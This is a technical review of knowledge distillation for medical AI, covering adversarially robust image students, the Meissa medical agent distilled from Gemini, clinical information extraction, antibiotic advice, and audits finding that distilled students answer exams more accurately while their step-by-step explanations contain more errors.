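The proof's step about slopes has a gap. The alignment term compares the slope of the loss, which is a weighted sum of the slopes of the class scores. The weight for each class is the probability the model gives it, minus 1 for the correct class. A perfect student must also have zero loss on the true labels, so it gives the correct class a probability of 1. Every weight is then zero, and so is the alignment term, regardless of the slopes of the class scores. The proof requires at least one nonzero weight, which contradicts the assumption of a perfect student. Even without the label loss, two models with more than two classes can have the same weighted sum but different class-score slopes. The conclusion would follow if training matched the slope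 of each class score directly, but only for images on which the student is perfect.

A second result drops both assumptions. It bounds the difference between the student's and teacher's losses on an altered image, using their losses on the original, the difference between their gradients, and how far each model departs from a straight line. The bound is too loose to guarantee much. At eight steps on CIFAR-10, the student's departure from a straight line alone adds at least 2.4 to the bound for every method, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The measurements still help explain why robust distillation works, because it brought the student's gradients as close to the teacher's as explicit alignment did (differences of 0.57 and 0.59, compared with 1.96 for ordinary distillation).

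### When a stronger teacher produces a weaker student

The most robust teacher available can produce a less robust student than a less robust teacher would. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (December 2025), Lee and Chung compared 15 publicly available robust teachers on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 students with six methods, including Goldblum and colleagues', and tested them with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks. The table shows five of the teachers, with student scores averaged over the six methods.

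| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 73.7% | 43.2% | 20% |
| 267 million | 64.2% | 50.2% | 68% |
| 36 million | 63.4% | 42.1% | 15% |
| 46 million | 56.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| 11 million | 55.5% | 45.4% | 37% |

The same student reached 46.5% when trained with TRADES and no teacher, which is better than it did with the most robust teacher. The 267-million-parameter teacher produced a better student than the 36- and 11-million-parameter ones, which is evidence against the usual explanation that the size gap between teacher and student is too wide.

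The last column, the share of transferable examples, tracks the student's robust accuracy more closely. To measure it, the researchers alter an image to attack the student, then show the altered image to the teacher. The example is transferable if the teacher's output is closer to its output under an attack designed for the teacher than to its output for the original image. The teacher can still classify the image correctly, as long as the attack makes it noticeably less sure. Across the 15 teachers, the share of transferable examples has a correlation of 0.94 with the student's robust accuracy, compared with −0.33 for the teacher's own robust accuracy.

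Teachers with few transferable examples make near-certain predictions on the student's adversarial examples. Their probabilities then carry little more information than a label, and the student starts memorizing its training images. With the 36-million-parameter teacher, the student's robust accuracy on test images fell 7.0 points from its peak during training, compared with 0.15 points with the 46-million-parameter teacher. Lee and Chung checked this explanation by gradually mixing true labels into a good teacher's outputs, and the students became less stable as the share of labels grew.

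They then gave more weight to images the teacher was unsure about after the attack. With the 366-million-parameter teacher, this raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method. It also raised the share of transferable examples from 20% to 33%. That share is therefore partly a result of good training, and can't be the whole cause of the student's robustness.

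A follow-up by Lee and Chung (2026), *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, treats low transferability as a symptom. ResNet-18 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images in all 60 of their robust training runs. The smaller MobileNetV2 had 8,979 such images, and a large WideResNet had 1,559. A large teacher may be confident about these images because it uses features the student can't represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorizing irrelevant details, which gives attackers something new to exploit.

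They prove this for a simplified two-layer student that cannot detect one of two useful features. If the teacher is unsure about examples that depend on the missing feature, the student's error under attack approaches zero. If the teacher is confident about them, the error stays at about 50% or more, even on new examples that the student has the features to classify. In tests with real images and five distillation methods, students of a confident teacher averaged 40.7% accuracy under attack, and students of an unsure teacher averaged 50.6%. They recommend training one small model adversarially, collecting the training images it gets wrong at its best point in training, and choosing the teacher least certain about those images.

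Shrinking the student also lowers robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) distilled a 46-million-parameter teacher into students of several sizes. Ordinary accuracy fell from 83.9% with 21 million parameters to 78.9% with 1 million, while robust accuracy fell from 53.5% to 44.3%.

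### Tests on medical images

Few researchers have tested learning from a robust teacher in medicine. *RoS-KD* (Jaiswal, Ashutosh and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It trained a ResNet-18 student on skin-lesion photographs and chest X-rays, using five teachers that had each learned from a different but overlapping part of the data. Under a PGD attack, the student's F1 score on skin lesions fell from 0.716 to 0.354, while the score of a student that gave all its teachers equal weight fell from 0.694 to 0.309. The new method helped slightly, but both students lost more than half their F1 score. None of the teachers had gone through adversarial training, so the experiment didn't test whether a student model for medical images inherits a teacher's robustness.

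*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) describes another study in which defensive distillation beat adversarial training on brain tumor scans. But that study used a simple one-step attack, and Goldblum and colleagues note that stronger attacks had already broken defensive distillation on ordinary photographs.

A small medical model isn't necessarily fragile. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, a simple five-layer network without adversarial training resisted attacks on X-rays, skin images and eye scans better than the much larger ResNet50.

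In *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, Shehu, Flomo and colleagues (2026) tested models on images with accidental damage such as blur, noise and stains. Their student has 234,000 parameters, about 1/48 as many as its teacher. The student scored 75.6% on damaged blood-cell images and the teacher 72.5%, although the teacher did better on clean ones. The two models have different designs, and this difference could explain the student's lead just as well as distillation.

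Their results also support the warning about confident teachers. On skin lesions, switching to a more accurate but overconfident teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 51.9% to 42.6%, with each lesion type weighted equally. Correcting the teacher's confidence raised it to 49.9%. The cause was partly specific to their method, which adjusts the teacher's scores for common and rare diagnoses but corrects too little when the teacher is overconfident.

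### What applies to language models

Typed text has no equivalent of shifting a pixel value by eight steps out of 255. A doctor can write "metformin" or "metfromin" but nothing in between, and changing one word can reverse the right answer. An attacker who has a language model's weights can calculate a small, harmful change to its word vectors, but the changed vectors may not correspond to any real word. Gradient alignment and its proof therefore offer little assurance about text.

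The training recipe is easier to adapt. A developer could add the outdated 2012 label to the metformin question and train the student to give the answer the teacher gave without it. This could also work for misspellings and reworded harmful requests, but it fails when the change should affect the answer. If the edit raises the patient's eGFR from 38 to 58, copying the old answer would teach the student to ignore the kidney test.

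The image results also suggest judging teachers by how well their students perform. Song and Zheng describe cases where a stronger language model also produced a weaker student, though it is unknown whether the cause was the teacher's confidence on questions too hard for the student.

If it was, response-based distillation could be especially risky, because the teacher's text usually looks the same whether its confidence in an answer was 95% or 55%. A developer who has only the text could ask the teacher each question several times, then either give less weight to questions where its answers differ or train on all the answers so that the student also learns the uncertainty.

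## Meissa: a medical agent distilled into a four-billion-parameter model

A medical agent decides whether to order a test, which tool to open and when it has enough information to answer. Agent distillation trains a small model on records of a larger model making those decisions. *Meissa* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters that reads text and images. The student learned only from the text output of its teacher, Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model from Google. The finished agent, published in March 2026, runs offline on a single graphics card.

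### Trajectories in three tiers

Each training example is a trajectory:

τ = (question, a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, a_T)

An action a is a short passage of reasoning followed by either a tool call or the final answer. An observation o is what the tool call returns. T is the number of tool calls, so T = 0 means the model answered directly. The student trains on these records with the ordinary text loss.

Meissa uses one format for four kinds of work. In tool calling, it examines chest X-rays with eight programs, including a classifier and a report writer. In image work, it zooms in or outlines a region, then examines the result. In debates, it plays several specialists and a moderator who decides the answer. In clinical simulations, it requests examinations and tests until it is ready to diagnose.

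The researchers sorted questions by how much help the student needed. The untrained student tried each question first, without tools. If the student was wrong, Gemini tried without tools. If Gemini was wrong too, it tried again as an agent, up to eight times.

| Tier | Who produced the trajectory | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The untrained student | 8,200 |
| Enhanced | Gemini without tools | 9,800 |
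| Agentic | Gemini with tools or other agents | 23,900 |

These figures add up to 41,900. *Meissa-4B* (2026), the team's model card, gives a total of 43,210. This fits the paper's breakdown by dataset better, because the direct examples in that breakdown add up to about 9,400. The agentic figure apparently counts two versions of each case, so it represents about 12,000 different cases.

Sorting the questions this way shows the student when to use a tool. Its training examples contain no tool calls for questions it could already answer, and several for questions both models got wrong. The sorting isn't perfect, since a lucky guess on a yes/no question puts a hard question in the easy tier.

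The researchers kept a trajectory only if it reached the right answer. The text loss rewards the student for copying every step, good or bad, so a trajectory in which Gemini misread a scan and did not correct the error would teach the student to do the same. Other filters removed malformed tool calls, repeated calls and truncated trajectories, and flagged reasoning that mentioned findings absent from both the question and the tool outputs.

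A right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning when a model gets eight attempts at a question. Random guessing would produce at least one right answer 99.6% of the time on a yes/no question (1 − (1/2)⁸) and 90% of the time on a four-option question (1 − (3/4)⁸). Some trajectories that reach the right answer may therefore contain faulty reasoning that the student copies.

The filters also discarded about 64,600 examples from the agentic tier, far more than they kept. A trajectory in which Gemini answered that it couldn't tell would fail the correctness check unless the reference answer was "maybe", so the student had almost no chance to learn when to give up.

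### One patient, from cough to diagnosis

The trained student handled this case in a simulation that builds patients from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. A 55-year-old former smoker has been coughing for eight weeks, has lost ten pounds and sweats at night.

1. Meissa asks for his vital signs, which are normal. It notes that he could still have tuberculosis or lung cancer.
2. It asks for a chest examination, which finds crackles in both lungs and dullness at the base of the right one. It suspects an infection or a mass in the right lower lobe.
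3. It orders an X-ray, which shows a cavity in the right upper lobe. It reasons that cavities are more common in tuberculosis than in cancer.
4. It orders a sputum test, which finds acid-fast bacteria, the group that includes the cause of tuberculosis. The culture is still pending.
5. It ends the case with the diagnosis "Tuberculosis", which is correct.

The order is sensible, with quick examinations first, then imaging, then a laboratory test to confirm the diagnosis. But the X-ray showed disease in a different part of the lung from the one Meissa suspected, and Meissa doesn't mention the discrepancy in its reasoning. It also decides that no further tests are needed, although related bacteria can produce the same sputum result. The benchmark scores only the final diagnosis, so neither lapse lowers Meissa's score.

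### Forward traces and retellings

Each accepted agentic trajectory went into the training data twice. The first version, the forward trace, is what Gemini wrote as it worked without knowing the answer, including hypotheses, doubts and wrong turns. For the second, Gemini was given the question, the correct answer and all the observations in a separate call, and had to rewrite the reasoning while keeping the same actions in the same order. The researchers discarded about 8% of these rewrites as too simple or too complicated.

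A retelling of the tuberculosis case might present the chest examination as a step toward tuberculosis, although the findings fitted cancer equally well at the time. The student model then has a tidier example to copy, but one that is more certain than the evidence allowed. Some retellings also include a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each step, generated by a model that already had the answer.

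Chen and colleagues retrained the student without some of this material. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The team generated trajectories from the training questions of the familiar benchmarks and used nothing from the unfamiliar ones in training.

| Training data | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All 16 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic tier only | 61.2 | 46.6 | 56.6 |
| Direct and agentic | 59.8 | 46.9 | 55.8 |
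| Enhanced and agentic | 63.7 | 51.0 | 59.7 |
| All tiers, forward traces only | 57.6 | 49.7 | 55.1 |
| All tiers, retellings only | 66.1 | 47.2 | 60.2 |
| Everything | 66.3 | 50.3 | 61.3 |

The enhanced tier matters most, since adding it to the other two raises the overall average by 5.5 points. Adding just the direct tier to the agentic tier lowers the average slightly. Nearly all the accuracy on familiar benchmarks comes from the retellings, though forward traces seem to help on unfamiliar ones.

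That last finding is less certain than it looks, because one of the five unfamiliar benchmarks has only 15 cases. A single case there moves the average across the five by 1.3 points, so the 2.5-point lead of forward traces over retellings is equivalent to about two cases on that benchmark.

A separate test on chest X-rays gives better evidence that the order of actions matters. When the researchers scrambled it in the training trajectories, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 55.1%.

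### How Meissa compares with larger models

The team tested Meissa on 13 benchmarks, three of them in two different ways, for a total of 16 settings. It beat the untrained student by an average of 17.3 points. Part of that gain comes from learning to operate the tools, because the untrained student had to work inside the same agent software and sometimes couldn't. On one pathology image, for example, the untrained student zoomed in on the same area repeatedly and never answered.

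In a more demanding comparison, Meissa scored an average of 6.1 points higher than a copy of the student trained on the same questions but only on the teacher's final answers. The lead ranged from 1.0 to 15.5 points across 11 settings, which exclude the clinical simulations. It averaged about 9 points on the three unfamiliar benchmarks and 5 on the familiar ones, so learning the steps seems to help most with new questions. However, the answer-only model had no tools, so the lead reflects both having tools and knowing how to use them.

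According to the abstract, Meissa matches or exceeds commercial frontier agents in 10 of 16 settings, but the results section says it ranks first or second in 10. The table supports the results section, with Meissa first in seven settings and second in three. In two of those three, it loses to Ophiuchus-7B, an open medical model. In the third, a debate about chest X-rays, it loses to Gemini by 59.4% to 64.0%. Meissa therefore beats the best commercial result in nine settings. The abstract's count of ten is correct only if it includes the chest X-ray debate, where Meissa beats GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, but not Gemini.

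Two of the nine wins are practically ties. Meissa leads Gemini by 65.2% to 65.0% on a set of chest X-ray questions, and it solved seven of 15 published clinical cases from NEJM while Gemini solved six. Seven of the nine wins are also on familiar benchmarks, which gave Meissa an advantage the commercial models probably lacked. These seven include the widest margin in the simulations, on the MIMIC-IV cases. Wizwand's *multi turn clinical simulation*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists 84.4% for Meissa on those cases, compared with 70.6% for Gemini in the paper.

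The next table shows the five unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Meissa | Best commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA, medical images | 5,000 | 82.8% | about 78% |
| ChestAgentBench, chest X-rays | 2,500 | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| MedXpertQA, expert-level questions | 2,000 | 36.0% | 69.2% |
| NEJM, published cases | 15 | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| NEJM Extended | 120 | 23.3% | 33.3% |

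Meissa's score of 23.3% on NEJM Extended is calculated from the paper's averages. GPT-4o scored 25.8% there, so the claim that Meissa matches or exceeds GPT-4o on these cases holds only for the average of the two sets, which gives a set of 15 cases the same weight as a set of 120.

Meissa does much better when the evidence is supplied with the question than when it has to rely on its own medical knowledge. It came first on PubMedQA, which provides a research abstract with each question. On MedQA, which uses licensing-exam questions, it scored 57.2% in the debate setting, compared with 88.7% for GPT-4V and 59.8% for the same model before training on trajectories. That training appears to have displaced a little of the model's medical knowledge.

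### Learning when to call a tool

Chen and colleagues used ChestAgentBench to measure what the student gained by choosing when to use tools. They compared it with one version that had to answer directly and another that had to use tools. They also calculated a hindsight score, which takes the better of those two forced versions on each question.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
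| Never uses tools | 54.2% | 1.2 s |
| Always uses tools | 45.9% | 10.6 s |
| Meissa chooses | 62.8% | 4.1 s |
| Better of the first two, with hindsight | 63.2% | 3.4 s |
| Gemini with tools | 72.7% | 87.2 s |

Always using tools was worse than never using them. Long tool outputs crowd a small model's context, and some are wrong. Meissa answered 72% of questions directly. It used tools for 4% of the questions the untrained student could already answer and for 97% of those that had required an agent.

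The researchers describe this as near-optimal selection, but the figures are almost too good for selection alone. They imply that tools helped on 9.0% of questions and hurt on 17.3%. If each answer depended only on whether Meissa used tools, it would have to choose correctly on more than 98% of the questions where the choice mattered. More likely, it uses tools differently when it chooses to than when the software forces it to, and so gets some questions right that both forced versions miss. In that case, the hindsight score isn't a true upper limit.

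A hospital could limit Meissa's tool calls with little loss of accuracy. Across all the settings, accuracy was 55.6% without tools, 60.4% with up to three calls and 61.3% with no limit. Tools helped mainly on hard questions, where accuracy rose from 38.5% to 60.4%, while accuracy on easy questions fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

Reinforcement learning is the other common way to teach these choices. *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (2026) reports that medical agents trained this way drifted into long monologues and used their tools less and less. Meissa avoids that problem by learning to copy fixed examples, which also removes the need to run every tool during training. But as with other training on fixed text, the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

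### Training time and the 22-fold speedup

Training took about 12 hours on eight A6000 graphics cards. The supplement gives the total as about 100 GPU-hours. The main text gives it as about 12 GPU-hours, which is a unit error, since eight cards running for 12 hours use 96 GPU-hours. Generating the data took about 105,000 calls to Gemini and cost $450.

When Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, replaced Gemini as the teacher, the student's overall accuracy fell by only about 3 points. With an open teacher, a hospital could generate trajectories from its own records without sending them to an outside company.

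The claimed 22-fold reduction in delay compares Meissa's 4.1 seconds with Gemini's 87.2, a ratio of about 21. Gemini's time includes calls over the internet and tools running on remote machines, and the researchers timed Gemini on 75 questions and Meissa on 2,500. Meissa also used tools less often than Gemini. When it had to use them on every question, it took 10.6 seconds, about one-eighth of Gemini's time. Answering most questions directly made it another 2.6 times faster.

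Neither factor isolates the effect of a smaller model, because the delay comparison doesn't include a larger open model running on the same cards with the same tools. The slow setup also wasn't the most accurate way to use Gemini. Gemini scored 76.2% on ChestAgentBench according to Wizwand's *Medical Visual Question Answering / Tool-use* leaderboard, apparently by answering directly, and a single call should take much less time than four rounds of tool use. A hospital that is allowed to send images to Google would give up 13 points of accuracy by choosing Meissa. Other hospitals would need to compare Meissa with other local models.

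### Failed tools and wrong observations

Chen and colleagues tested some kinds of disturbance by taking questions from three image benchmarks on which Meissa had used tools and changing what it received.

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.2% |
| Tool outputs reworded | 73.4% |
| Prompt format altered | 71.9% |
| Tools switched off | 71.4% |
| Returned images replaced with blank ones | 67.4% |
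| Returned images replaced with random ones | 60.3% |

Meissa handles changed wording and missing tools well. The researchers take its large drop in accuracy with random images as evidence that it uses what its tools return. The drop also points to a weakness, because accuracy was 11 points lower with random images than with no tools. The retrieval agent MedAgent-R1 had a similar weakness with unrelated passages.

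When tools actually failed on ChestAgentBench, Meissa reached the right answer in 10 of the 14 cases where recovery was possible. In one case, it located a fractured rib even though two of its four tools had failed. In another, it searched a normal X-ray for abnormalities until the software stopped it after 25 rounds.

Some of Meissa's mistakes break rules that its teacher, Gemini, followed. Gemini's instructions for chest X-rays allowed at most four tool calls and ranked the tools by reliability for each kind of finding. Meissa's instructions left these rules out so that it would learn them from the examples. Yet in one published failure, Meissa called six tools, all of which found the lungs normal, and then described a thickened bronchus that none of them had reported.

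In another, the patient had a tumor, but a tool that marks the location of any phrase it receives drew a box for "tension pneumothorax", a collapsed lung under pressure. Meissa treated the box as confirmation, although a second tool had not found the condition and the report writer had described something else. Gemini's instructions rank the report writer above the marking tool for this condition. These selected examples don't show how often the rules fail to carry over, but a developer could measure that by counting violations in the student's trajectories.

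None of the 13 benchmarks contains harmful requests, and the study doesn't test calibration or report an attack success rate before or after training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Meissa has no reliable measure of its own uncertainty and no way to decline an unfamiliar case. They call for human oversight in any clinical use, but the model card rules out clinical use altogether.

The experiments show that much of Gemini's skill at using tools transferred to a far smaller model. Whether robustness also transferred is unknown, because the researchers didn't test Gemini with the same blank images, random images and disabled tools. Meissa's 13.9-point loss with random images could come from a weakness in Gemini, from the training, or from the student model as it was before training.

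## Students that answer better and explain worse

Finding a fact in a patient's record is a narrower task than diagnosing the patient, and small students can learn it well. *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* (Woo, Burkhart and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to teach smaller Llama models to check whether patients meet the entry criteria of a clinical trial. The 8-billion-parameter student beat its teacher on two of three tests. Students that learn to explain a diagnosis have done less well. In an audit from May 2026, distillation made a student's exam answers more accurate but its explanations much less accurate.

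### Extracting trial criteria from patient records

The teacher read 10,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an older release of the MIMIC hospital records. For each summary, it wrote about 20 yes/no questions, 20 questions with a number as the answer, and 20 that sounded relevant but couldn't be answered from the summary. With each question, it supplied the answer, an exact quotation supporting it, a short explanation and a difficulty rating. This produced about 634,000 examples. Students with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters trained on them with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits to save memory.

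The first test used 1,000 new questions from the teacher, with answers that human reviewers had corrected. The second used a 2018 research challenge with 288 patient records and 13 trial criteria. For the third, the researchers wrote 23 questions based on a trial of apixaban, a blood thinner, and answered them by hand for 100 patient notes. The apixaban scores below are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients who meet a criterion and patients who don't.

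| Model | Teacher's questions, before | After | Apixaban criteria, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 68.4% | 89.1% | 84.0% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3B | 71.1% | 86.7% | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| Llama 1B | 31.0% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 78.4% |
| Teacher, 70B | 76.1% | | 88.7% | |

On the 2018 challenge, the teacher remained the best model. The 8B student improved on its untrained version there, and the smaller students did worse.

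Most of the 8B student's lead on the first test came from recognizing missing information. On yes/no questions that the summary couldn't answer, the untrained 8B model was right 27.7% of the time, the teacher 69.5% and the student 88.0%. A student can beat its teacher here because the teacher wrote each question with the answer in view, which is easier than having to find the answer. A version trained without unanswerable questions never recognized that a yes/no question had no answer. The 1B student recognized nearly all the unanswerable questions but found only 40.2% of the numbers that were in the summaries.

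The supporting quotations and explanations also mattered. On the 2018 challenge, a version trained without them did worse than the untrained 8B model.

Splitting a question into simpler parts also helped. When the researchers asked the 8B student directly whether a patient's creatinine had ever been too high, its balanced accuracy was 0.819. This rose to 0.894 when they asked only for the highest value and used ordinary code to compare that value with the limit.

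Woo and colleagues estimate that checking 23 criteria for 10,000 patients would cost $929 in rented computing with an 8B model and $4,066 with the teacher. They also found mistakes in the training examples. The teacher sometimes gave only one end of a range such as 60–70%, and it once reported the digits in a privacy redaction as a patient's result.

Extraction can be even more accurate when it is limited to a single type of report. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) reports 99.65% accuracy for a distilled student that extracts data from heart-scan reports. People checked the quality of the student's training data.

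### KRAL and antibiotic advice

Choosing an antibiotic requires judgment as well as facts. *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes KRAL, a system built at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. In the paper's late-2026 revision, the student is Qwen3.8-27B and the teacher is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The student was first trained on about 35,000 teacher-written answers based mainly on the hospital's guidelines. It was then trained with GRPO on 696 patient cases, with rewards for matching the teacher's searches and recommendations.

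On 123 cases from the hospital, the model's score rose from 0.748 out of 1 to 0.804 after the first stage of training and 0.862 after the second. Letting the model search the hospital's guidelines while answering raised the score to 0.895. On 100 published cases covering broader medical questions, training raised the score from 0.509 to 0.629, but searching the guidelines lowered it to 0.600.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also the judge, so the scores may favor a student that writes like its teacher. Each score averages five ratings, including correctness, reasoning and concision, so a response can score well even if it contains a false statement. The KRAL team warns that these scores don't adequately capture wrong doses, allergies or drug interactions.

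### Judging the reasoning one step at a time

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checked individual statements instead. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote step-by-step solutions to training questions from MedQA, the set of US licensing-exam questions. The student model, Qwen3-8B, learned to reproduce those solutions.

This raised accuracy by both of the usual measures, from 72.9% to 76.3% with a single answer per test question and from 74.7% to 84.4% with the most common of 64 answers.

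The audit of the reasoning had four stages:

1. The researchers took the first of the 64 solutions to each of the 1,273 test questions.
2. Software split it into steps at the numbered lines, or into paragraphs if it had none.
3. Kimi-K2.6, a large language model, judged each step separately. It saw the question, the options, the correct answer and that one step. Its instructions were to ignore tone and confidence and label the facts correct, wrong or uncertain.
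4. The error rate was the number of wrong steps divided by the number of wrong and correct steps, leaving out the uncertain ones.

| Model | Accuracy with 64 votes | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before distillation | 74.7% | 7,081 | 3,117 | 30.6% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.4% | 4,058 | 4,113 | 50.3% |
| Distilled from Qwen3-14B | 78.8% | 4,749 | 3,312 | 41.1% |
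| DeepSeek-V3.2 itself | not reported | 5,700 | 1,194 | 17.3% |

The student's reasoning was therefore worse than both its teacher's and its own before training. The weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, produced a smaller gain in accuracy and a smaller rise in reasoning errors.

The distilled student also wrote shorter solutions. Correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per question, while wrong steps rose by about a third, from 2.4 to 3.2. Much of the increase in the error rate therefore comes from the loss of correct steps.

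Keeping only solutions with the right answer doesn't solve the problem. On the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Meissa's developers filtered their teacher's trajectories by the final answer, and many developers do the same when they train one model on another's solutions. Solutions from a student like this one would pass that filter with more than a third of their steps wrong.

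A clinical expert also judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. After weighting to match the full set, the error rates were 27.4% for the student before distillation, 40.7% for the student after it and 2.4% for the teacher. If each model supplied about 50 steps, the 13-point difference between the two versions of the student could be due to chance, but the teacher's lead is too large for that. The expert's judgments therefore support the direction of the main result but can't confirm its size.

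### How voting can improve while the reasoning gets worse

A vote over four options is correct if the right option gets the most votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of a model's 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, 26 give the right one and 8 give something else. If distillation moves eight votes from the wrong answer to the right one, the right answer wins by 34 to 22. The vote is now correct, but any of those 34 solutions may contain false statements.

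Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in the real votes. They grouped the questions by where the right answer had ranked before distillation.

| Right answer's rank before | Questions | Change in its share of votes | Became right | Became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | −2.2 points | 0 | 40 |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 points | 123 | 0 |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 points | 21 | 0 |
| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 points | 8 | 0 |
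| Never chosen | 48 | +18.5 points | 7 | 0 |

Across all questions, the right answer's share of the votes rose by only 4.7 points, from 71.4% to 76.2%. Voting accuracy rose by twice as much because the gains were concentrated where the right answer had been a close second. (The counts in the table give a final accuracy of 84.1%, slightly below the reported 84.4%.) The reasoning got worse in every group, so the extra reasoning errors don't come only from hard questions the student had newly learned to answer.

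The researchers think the student learned to write like an expert without learning all the facts an expert would use. They tested an alternative explanation, that the student picks an answer first and then writes reasons to justify it. If so, it should give its final answer a high probability before writing any reasoning. That probability instead fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

Experiments in mathematics and programming show that a small model can struggle to use a teacher's correct solution. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and asked them to finish it. On average, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 91.9% of the time. This test checks the final result, so it doesn't establish why medical explanations get worse, but it suggests choosing training solutions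 that the student can follow.

### Better calibration of the answers

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If half of a model's answers have 90% confidence but only 80% of them are right, that group adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to the expected calibration error (ECE). In the MedQA audit, distillation lowered the ECE from 0.096 to 0.034. It also lowered the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), from 0.158 to 0.106.

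Both measures concern only the final answer. The student's explanations also became less reliable, but it used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, so a doctor reading them gets little warning of the change. Those words still helped to identify errors within a solution, because steps that contained them were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong in both versions of the model.

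The improvement also depends on how a system measures confidence. The audit's figures appear to come from how the 64 votes split, which requires generating 64 answers instead of one. Asking a model to state its confidence takes less computation but is often much less accurate. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation with a teacher that could see a worked solution. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, while its average stated confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2%. The gap narrowed because accuracy rose more than confidence, but the student was still far too confident.

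Changing the training text reduced the problem. The student attempted each question several times, and its actual success rate replaced the confidence in the text that it would otherwise have copied. After this change, the student's average confidence fell to 38.2%, about 12 points below its accuracy.

Training a student on a teacher's probabilities can also pass on the teacher's overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher was 74.5% confident but 44.7% accurate on a set of mathematics questions, and its student was 48% confident but 26.6% accurate.

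A lower ECE doesn't always mean that a model's confidence is a better guide to which answers are wrong. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version with extra medical training, on 1,552 questions from Spain's residency exam. MedGemma had a slightly lower ECE because it was less confident about everything, but it was 2.3 points less accurate, and its confidence was no better than Gemma's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

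There is even less evidence about agents such as Meissa. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, found no study that tested how well a distilled agent predicts its own success over a whole trajectory.

### Different judges, students and subjects

The error rate of 50.3% depends heavily on the judge. With GLM-4-32B, a smaller model, as the judge, the error rate was 9.7% before distillation and 17.3% after. With Hunyuan-A13B, it was 18.2% before and 26.0% after. Both models labeled more than half the steps uncertain. If all the uncertain steps were correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points with GLM and 0.25 with Hunyuan. Kimi labeled only 9% of steps uncertain, and its increase stays near 18 points whether those steps are counted as correct or wrong. The evidence for a large increase therefore comes mainly from Kimi.

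Jiang and colleagues ruled out several other problems with that judge. When they hid the correct answer from Kimi on 500 questions, the error rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. It also rose when they swapped the two models' writing styles before judging and when they split the text in other ways.

Hiding the answer from Kimi weakened one of their more striking results. When Kimi could see the answer, the error rate for steps that propose or compare diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. With the answer hidden, it rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. Kimi had probably marked some reasonable hypotheses as wrong because they didn't lead to the expected answer.

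Answer keys and human experts can also be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a check of 612 medical exam questions, most of which leading models had disagreed on or missed. The check found problems with 125 of the answer keys. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), medical reviewers found errors in 12.2% of the reference solutions. Such errors make absolute rates less reliable, but they are less likely to explain the difference between the two versions of a student because they affect both.

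The audit also covered other students on 500 MedQA questions, with one solution per question.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step errors before | Step errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 76.6% | 31.0% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |

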